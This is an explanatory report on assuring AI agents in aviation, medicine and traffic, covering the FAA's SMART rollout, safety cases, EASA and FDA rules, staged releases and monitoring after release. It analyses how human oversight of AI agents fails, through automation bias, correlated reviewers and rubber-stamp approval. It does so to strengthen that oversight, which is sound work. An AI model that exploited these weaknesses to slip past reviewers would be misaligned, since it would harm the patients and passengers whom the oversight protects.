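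On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centers. By the agency's count, 180 flights had by then taken new routes with SMART's help. The flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency. Even if none of the 180 changes had caused a safety problem, the rate of such problems could still be as high as one in 60, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

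Critics mostly object to how the FAA introduced SMART. The controllers' union said it had no part in the system's design, testing or implementation (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers received no training on SMART before the launch (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). He later said that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

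In a letter dated 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), lawmakers warned that automation bias is worse among overworked staff. They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk assessment and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede any nationwide use. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded the system after 50 days.

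Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that the FAA replied that it was still testing SMART and training employees. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had not yet received any substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, adds that the lawmakers raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. The critics are nearly all Democrats opposing a Republican administration's project, and they haven't identified an unsafe recommendation. But their request for the test results is reasonable, because the FAA must have them if it validated the system.

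It is unclear whether several of the overseer's needs are met here. One question in the letter is whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. In *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, Klawans (2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the advice, but the FAA says local managers make that choice. Airways Magazine found no public description of those managers' training or their criteria for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. If the reports of retaliation are true, some staff may hesitate to object.

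The chain of reviewers may also be weaker than it looks. If three people each miss 10% of bad recommendations independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all look at the same SMART forecast, and each assumes the others have checked it, they could miss nearly the same ones.

### Can planning advice stay separate from safety?

The FAA has a good technical argument that SMART is separate from safety-critical systems. When a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide on 13 November, the agency ruled SMART out as a cause and noted that it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If SMART's software crashes, radar and radio should therefore keep working.

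The advice can still affect safety through the people who follow it. Suppose SMART predicts that a storm will clear and recommends sending five more flights through a sector that would otherwise hold 15. If the storm stays, the controller has 20 aircraft and less room for them. With a third more aircraft, the number of pairs that could conflict rises by 81%, from 105 to 190. She may then have less time to check each proposal from a tool such as the heading agent, and may miss more of the dangerous ones.

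Controllers can prevent this by refusing to accept more aircraft, or managers can divide the sector between two controllers if enough staff are available. Planning mistakes can usually be corrected over several hours, and good planning decisions make overloads less common. SMART could well make flying safer overall.

The FAA itself links planning to separation. Its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" and says that controllers keep aircraft separated and "SMART helps them do that". If good plans help controllers keep aircraft apart, bad plans can make it harder, so the hazard analysis should cover both effects. The FAA could publish how often sectors exceeded their planned traffic with and without SMART's recommendations. The public would learn more about safety from those figures than from the minutes and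 gallons saved.

### Approval, veto and later review

SMART's reviewers approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. For faster decisions, a person can supervise and veto the agent's actions, or review them afterwards. The important difference is what happens when the person is distracted:

| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | Time available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Nothing happens | Minutes to days | Signing a drug order, or accepting a new heading |
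| Supervising with a veto | The action goes ahead | Tens of seconds to minutes | Stopping an agent that is gradually changing signal timings across a district |
| Reviewing afterwards | The action has already happened | Hours to weeks | Checking a sample of an agent's decisions at one junction |

Requiring a person's approval before the system acts is usually safest when waiting is harmless. When waiting is dangerous, as with a patient whose blood pressure is falling, a veto may be better because treatment doesn't depend on someone answering a message. For a veto to work, the alert must come early enough for the person to understand the situation, and the person must be able to stop the action partway through without making things worse. An operator supervising 50 junctions can't watch them all, so her veto is useful only if something draws her attention to the right one.

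Reviewing decisions after they take effect can't protect the first people an agent harms. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one decision in 1,000 and reviewers check a random 5% of its decisions. They need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. By then the agent has made 60,000 decisions, about 60 of them wrong. This may be acceptable if the mistake is a green light that lasts ten seconds too long, but not if it is a wrong drug dose. Reviewers find problems much sooner if they choose cases by outcome, for example by checking every patient who returned to hospital within a week.

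A person can also exercise control in advance, like the clinician who sets UpDoc's dosing plan. She can set the limits carefully once rather than make hundreds of hurried dosing decisions, and she doesn't have to be present when the software calculates each dose. Her limits work only for situations she anticipated, so someone still has to review what happens.

### When people are too slow

Some decisions leave no time for human approval. Auto GCAS, the system that stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, acts when less than 1.5 seconds remain to begin a recovery. A pilot who had to read a message and press a button would often be too late, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond at all. Requiring approval would kill people whom the automation could have saved. A late human instruction can also conflict with a correct automatic one, as in the Überlingen collision. Supporters of more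 autonomy cite such cases to argue that automation should act without human input wherever people can't react fast enough.

A person who can't react in time can't serve as a safeguard by approving individual actions, and a safety case that counts her as one is wrong. But someone can still decide in advance where the system may operate, switch it off when its sensors become unreliable, and study every activation afterwards. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does one narrow job with a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could test thoroughly. Its success is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that manages a whole sector of airspace.

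Sometimes people have little time to check a system's proposals only because the system acts late. The heading agent works 4 to 12 minutes ahead, so a controller can check its proposals. If the developers redesigned it to act 30 seconds before a conflict, they could say that no person was fast enough to supervise it, but their redesign would have caused the problem.

Removing the person also makes the agent's target stricter. In the earlier calculation, the heading agent could make one dangerous proposal in 130,000 because controllers caught 99% of them. Without controllers, the limit becomes one in 13 million. Testers would need about 39 million proposals without a dangerous one to support that figure with 95% confidence. The simulator that could produce enough proposals for the old target in eight days would have to run for more than two years. The stricter target also applies if a controller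 stays but approves everything, because nobody is catching the agent's mistakes.

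## Approving an agent, releasing it in stages and controlling changes

By this point, the heading agent's developers have a hazard analysis, a numerical target, test results and some studies of controllers. They must now use these in a safety case to convince an authority that the agent is safe enough for a working control room. Because approval covers a particular version in a particular setting, they also need a plan for introducing the agent gradually and handling later changes.

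### A safety case for the heading agent

A safety case starts with one top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. Bloomfield and Rushby add "defeaters", which are written doubts about particular steps. The developers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished.

The top claim for the heading agent could use the target calculated earlier:

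> In the named sector, with controllers trained to use it, the heading agent causes no more than 1.55 accidents per 10 billion flight hours.

A compact case might have six sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard analysis covers the ways the agent could contribute to a collision | An analysis of every command, reviewed by controllers | The analysts missed a hazard, as happened with MCAS |
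| 2. At most one proposal in 130,000 is dangerous | 390,000 simulated proposals with no dangerous one, plus learning-assurance records | Real aircraft climb less predictably than simulated ones |
| 3. Controllers catch at least 99% of dangerous proposals | Simulator trials with planted errors | Planted errors are common, so controllers are more alert than at work |
| 4. At most one in 1,000 of the missed proposals leads to a collision | Records of past losses of separation | A wrong height from a transponder misleads both the agent and the collision warning system |
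| 5. The agent shows no headings outside its operational domain | Tests with old radar data and simulated emergencies | The agent doesn't know about an emergency until someone enters it |
| 6. The installed version is the one the developers tested | Records of every software version | A supplier changed a component without telling anyone |

If the agent makes two proposals per flight hour, the figures in the table give the top claim:

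2 × (1 ÷ 130,000) × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to work like this, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. Any condition a step depends on becomes a claim of its own. One condition here is that the agent makes no more than two proposals per flight hour. Another is that controllers catch 99% of the *dangerous* proposals, which may be harder to recognise than ordinary poor ones.

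Small doubts about each sub-claim can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. If the developers are 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims, the doubts could total 30% in the worst case, leaving only 70% confidence in the top claim. To be 95% confident overall, they would need about 99.2% confidence in each sub-claim. For the second sub-claim, they would have to simulate about 620,000 proposals without a dangerous one, instead of 390,000.

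Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured (here, 390,000 safe proposals in a simulator) from what the developers want to conclude (that the agent will be safe in real traffic). A reviewer should ask how likely an unsafe agent would have been to pass. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the agent is safe, and a safe agent passes 95% of the time. If an unsafe agent passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to 95%. But if the simulator leaves out the slow climbs that cause the agent's errors, an unsafe agent might pass 90% of the time, and the same result raises confidence only to 51%.

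Arguments from design can avoid some of these problems. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is a stronger argument than a calculation showing that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, the heading agent has no link to the cockpit, so a fault in it can't turn an aircraft unless a controller gives the instruction.

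The third sub-claim is the weakest, and a reviewer should not accept the top claim on this evidence. The developers could assume a lower catch rate and accept a stricter target for the agent, or ask for approval of something more limited, such as a trial in which nobody acts on the headings.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise, and the contractor left about 40% of the hazards marked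 "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, has argued that safety cases encourage this mistake because engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it a "risk case" and make it shorter and easier for the people who operate the aircraft to understand.

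Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. They recommend recording doubts in writing and preparing counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. Developers can also keep refuted doubts on file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can check the answer.

How well these remedies work depends on who raises the doubts. A team under pressure to finish may write down only doubts that it can already answer. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting an argument is that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement, but a group of people with the same background may miss information that others would think of. For the heading agent, the authority could therefore ask working controllers and an independent team to write down their own doubts.

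Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance can go wrong in three ways. It can address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain its claims to the public. The safety frameworks they had examined by late 2024 relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjusting the model when the testers succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse, because the component that nobody fully understands is also the protection. They also think that developers can't get from everyday reliability to the reliability a critical system needs by putting more effort into the same methods.

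Software may soon help write these arguments. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, a tool for engineers working through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. Such a tool could make it easier to write a persuasive case for an unsafe system, but reviewers could also use one to look for reasons to doubt a case.

### Who decides in Europe

A European air traffic provider that wanted to use the heading agent would mostly follow rules written before modern AI. It would have to assess the safety of the change and notify its national authority, which can review the assessment and withhold approval. EASA would probably also have to certify the agent, because European law requires certification of ground equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart.

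EASA's specific rules for AI are still proposals. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for them, sets out four tasks: general requirements, guidance on meeting them, changes to the rules for the parts of aviation that the EU's AI Act names, and changes to the rules for other areas such as aerodromes. The regulations EASA expects to amend include those on air traffic services, controllers' licences and ground equipment.

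NPA 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025, covers the first task. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the second proposal, for individual parts of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled that consultation for the first quarter, but EASA had still not published the proposal in September. The plan schedules final decisions on both proposals for 2027. EASA can adopt the general specifications itself, but the European Commission has to amend the binding regulations.

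The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 requires the Commission to take these into account when it writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, extends that duty to seven more articles of EU aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide, quotes the regulation's description of this as a "technical correction" and notes that the aviation authorities keep their existing powers.

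The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements themselves. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA's general AI specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed; decision planned for 2027 |
| EASA's AI rules for individual parts of aviation | Proposal still to come in September 2026; decision planned for 2027 |
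| AI Act requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some traffic management | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

It may be unclear whether an agent that controls traffic signals is a high-risk system. *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force*, by the European transport partnership ERTICO, explains that the new definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely to optimise performance, for convenience or for general assistance. A supplier could argue that separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights, so its agent only reduces delays. But the agent could still fill a junction with cars and block an ambulance, so the city should ask for a hazard analysis however the agent is classified.

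Companies have more time to comply than they expected, but the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recommends that they start classifying their systems, testing them and dealing with suppliers now. Dealing with suppliers could take the longest when a hospital agent uses another company's language model.

### Who decides in the United States

The FAA reviews a learned component under existing rules as part of the aircraft that contains it, rather than certifying the software separately. An approval for one type of aircraft doesn't automatically cover the same software in another. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of their certification work, including flight-deck automation (Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agreement could save manufacturers from preparing two different sets of evidence,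 but it doesn't set a common standard for AI.

Air traffic control is different because the FAA both runs and regulates the service. When it introduced SMART, its tool for planning routes and schedules, the FAA both wanted the tool and judged whether it was ready. An internal safety office can challenge such a decision, but outsiders can't check it unless the FAA publishes its evidence. This is one reason the lawmakers' request for SMART's test results matters.

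Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. UpDoc took this route, with d-Nav as the comparison device. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI has not changed these routes.

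Equivalence is a reasonable test for a dosing rule that works like an older one. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that interviews patients and decides what to ask, because there may be no earlier device whose record could help predict how the new one will behave.

### From shadow operation to sampling

Developers can collect some of the missing evidence by releasing an agent in stages. Each stage needs its own safety case, but the early ones have to prove much less because people are still protecting the patients or passengers. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the stages could be:

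1. **Shadow operation.** Doctors renew prescriptions as usual, and the developers later compare the agent's decisions with theirs.
2. **Narrow scope.** The agent starts work at one clinic with a few drugs that are safe for most people and easy to stop.
3. **Full human review.** A doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Once the results are good enough, the developers can add drugs and clinics, each with a new period of full review.
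4. **Sampling.** The agent acts alone, and doctors check a random share of its decisions as well as every case in which the patient later needs hospital care.

The developers should write down beforehand which results will move the agent to the next stage and which will return it to an earlier one. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to explain away a week of poor results.

Utah is trying a version of this with Doctronic, a company whose AI system questions patients online and renews their prescriptions. The trial, which the state announced in January 2026, covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a physician, although it is supposed to refer cases when it is unsure.

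Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But even if the physicians find no mistakes in 250 reviews, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to review 3,000 renewals and find no mistakes. Drugs in the same class can also need different checks, and some of them may hardly appear among the first 250 reviews. Physicians who read only the conversation can miss a problem that never came up in it, such as new kidney disease.

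Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 496 of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). That is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewals, and a match doesn't prove that either plan was right. It will be more useful to know how many renewals physicians changed during the trial, why they changed them, and how many patients came to harm afterwards.

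In a more cautious version of the trial, physicians could review each of the 2,750 renewals after the 250th within a day, soon enough to stop most patients from taking many doses of a wrong drug. They would move to sampling only after that. Utah can waive its own rules about who may renew a prescription, but it can't exempt a product from federal medical device law.

### UpDoc's plan for future changes

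Staged release produces evidence about one version of an agent, but developers will want to improve the agent. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to decide whether each significant change to a cleared device needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan reduces this work by listing future changes and the tests for each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans in 2022.

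The FDA authorised a plan for UpDoc when it cleared the app. Its summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for blood sugar, the maximum dose a clinician can set, and which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar
- insulin products, such as newly approved versions and updated dosing ranges
- dosing features, such as adjustments for meals
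- the user interface, including languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- ways of entering data, such as a new glucose monitor or Apple's HealthKit

UpDoc has to pass all its automated tests after every change, including regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Clinical experts also review the changes, and the company tests them with users where the risk justifies it. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in converting units. Some glucose meters use a different scale, and a reading of 10 on one scale equals 180 on the other, so if the software missed the conversion, it would treat high blood sugar as dangerously low. The company also has to tell users what has changed and keep records linking each change to its reason and its tests.

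Automated testing works well for changes with one right answer, such as unit conversions, because engineers can check thousands of them in seconds. It is harder to test whether the conversational agent understands a Mandarin speaker who describes dizziness indirectly, yet the plan classes new languages as user interface changes, along with colours and icons. A perfect score on automated tests would be little evidence that the agent understands such a patient unless the tests included many realistic conversations in Mandarin.

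Adjusting doses for meals is also more than a small update. The plan requires every change to leave "core clinical decision-making" as it is, but how much insulin a patient should take for a meal is a clinical decision. The company and the FDA may have agreed on a precise limit, but the public summary doesn't give one.

Other countries are still working out their approach. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the UK's device regulator found it needed guidance on these plans after the second phase of AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate medical AI.

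### When a supplier changes the model

None of UpDoc's listed categories covers replacing the model behind its conversational agent. Such a replacement would be difficult to put in a plan, because the manufacturer would have to describe a model that another company hasn't built yet and predict which of the agent's answers would change.

A manufacturer can reduce the problem by using a fixed version of the model and signing a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of any change. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the manufacturer then has to test a new one on the supplier's schedule. Running a downloaded model avoids this, although the manufacturer may miss security improvements.

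The manufacturer can also watch for changes by giving the model the same set of test cases every day. Suppose the set has 1,000 cases and an update raises the rate of a dangerous error from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one such error in a day's test would rise from about 10% to 63%, so a single day's results might not reveal the problem. Over a week, the manufacturer would expect seven errors instead of 0.7. That would be a clear warning, but patients would have used the worse model for that week. Testing an update before patients receive it is much safer, but it requires the supplier's cooperation.

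Bloomfield and Rushby treat distributing updates as a separate risk. It uses up part of the total risk that society will tolerate from a system, so the other parts have to be safer.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a voluntary master file for general-purpose models. The agency already accepts master files from companies that supply materials or components for devices. The supplier sends confidential information directly to the FDA, and a manufacturer that uses the component gets permission to refer to the file without seeing it. For a language model, the file could describe the training data, the test results and the supplier's procedure for releasing updates. The FDA could examine this information once and use it when reviewing many devices.

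It might also persuade suppliers to disclose what they would never show a customer. But because the file is voluntary, a supplier that earns little from medicine may not bother. A device manufacturer that can't read the file can't use it to find hazards in its own product. And the file would be reliable only if the supplier updated it with every new version, which is when manufacturers most need the information.

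Even a complete file couldn't show that a model is safe for triage, because each developer still has to analyse the hazards of their own application. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would help those developers most. One useful claim would be that the supplier will keep a version unchanged for three years and give six months' notice before withdrawing it. That claim would be easier to verify than "safe for medical use", and a manufacturer could use it directly in a safety case.

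### Waymo's freeway restriction

Regulators can restrict an agent after it has entered service, as California did on 11 November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

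Waymo has a strong overall safety record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large.

The record and the restriction are compatible because the 82% is an average over everything the cars did, and closed freeways make up a tiny part of that. Dangerous behavior around closures would barely change the average, even though it might put construction workers there at serious risk. Several cars made the mistake, which also suggests a shared flaw that could appear wherever cars running the same software encounter a similar closure.

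The figures are also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is only slightly below the human average.

California responded proportionately by barring the cars from the conditions in which they had failed and letting them keep running where there was the most evidence that they were safe. If it had stopped the whole service, some passengers would have gone back to human drivers, who have more injury crashes according to Waymo's figures. Waiting until someone got hurt would have meant ignoring a clear warning. Similarly, if an agent makes mistakes about one type of drug, a hospital could withdraw its permission to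 handle that type. But this works only if developers have separated the agent's functions well enough to switch one off.

### Less certainty before release and more monitoring after it

Some faults will appear only after release, however careful the developers are. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether stronger monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

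Supporters can point out that most trials before release are too small to detect rare harms, because detecting them can take tens of thousands of patients. If the agent is beneficial, patients who wait years for a trial that large lose the benefit, and some may die. Monitoring after release would also include the very old, the very ill and people with unusual combinations of diseases, whom trials often leave out. American law already requires the FDA to consider whether controls after release could reduce the amount of evidence of effectiveness that a device needs for premarket approval.

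The main objection to monitoring is that people are harmed before a problem is found. These patients may not know they are providing evidence that the manufacturer would otherwise have had to collect in a trial, with their consent. Companies also have less reason to finish the research once they are selling the product, and regulators find it hard to withdraw it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011 on limited evidence. A larger trial reported in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but the agency didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

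Software can be faster to stop than a drug, as Waymo's pause showed, but the manufacturer first has to find out that something is wrong. Suppose a clinical agent handles 10,000 cases a day and seriously harms one patient in 5,000, or two a day. Suppose also that the manufacturer investigates after five reports.

| Monitoring | Patients harmed before the fifth report | Patients harmed before the agent stops | Total |
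|---|---|---|---|
| One harm in ten leads to a report; the investigation takes 30 days | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Eight in ten lead to a report; the agent stops within a day | About 6 | 2 | About 8 |

Good monitoring prevents more than 90% of the harm in this example. A smaller release helps less, because it gives people time to react but doesn't make hidden errors easier to see. If the agent with poor monitoring handled only 200 cases a day, about one patient would be harmed during the investigation instead of 60, but 50 would still be harmed before the fifth report, although over a longer period.

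Bloomfield and Rushby propose judging such decisions by how much harm a wrong approval could do before anyone detects it, and whether recovery is possible. An agent that makes traffic queues longer does well on both counts, because detectors measure the queues and engineers can restore the old timings. A triage agent that wrongly sends people home does badly, because some of them will die and others will go to a different hospital that doesn't know about the agent's advice.

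The FDA could accept a smaller trial for a triage agent if the manufacturer had already shown that it could trace what happened to nearly every patient, but it should not accept weaker evidence in exchange for a general promise to monitor. EASA's questions for applicants are a good starting point for a monitoring plan, since they cover how an organisation will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The approval should also state what result will stop the agent and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, the manufacturer and the regulator could spend months arguing over the data while patients continue to use the agent.
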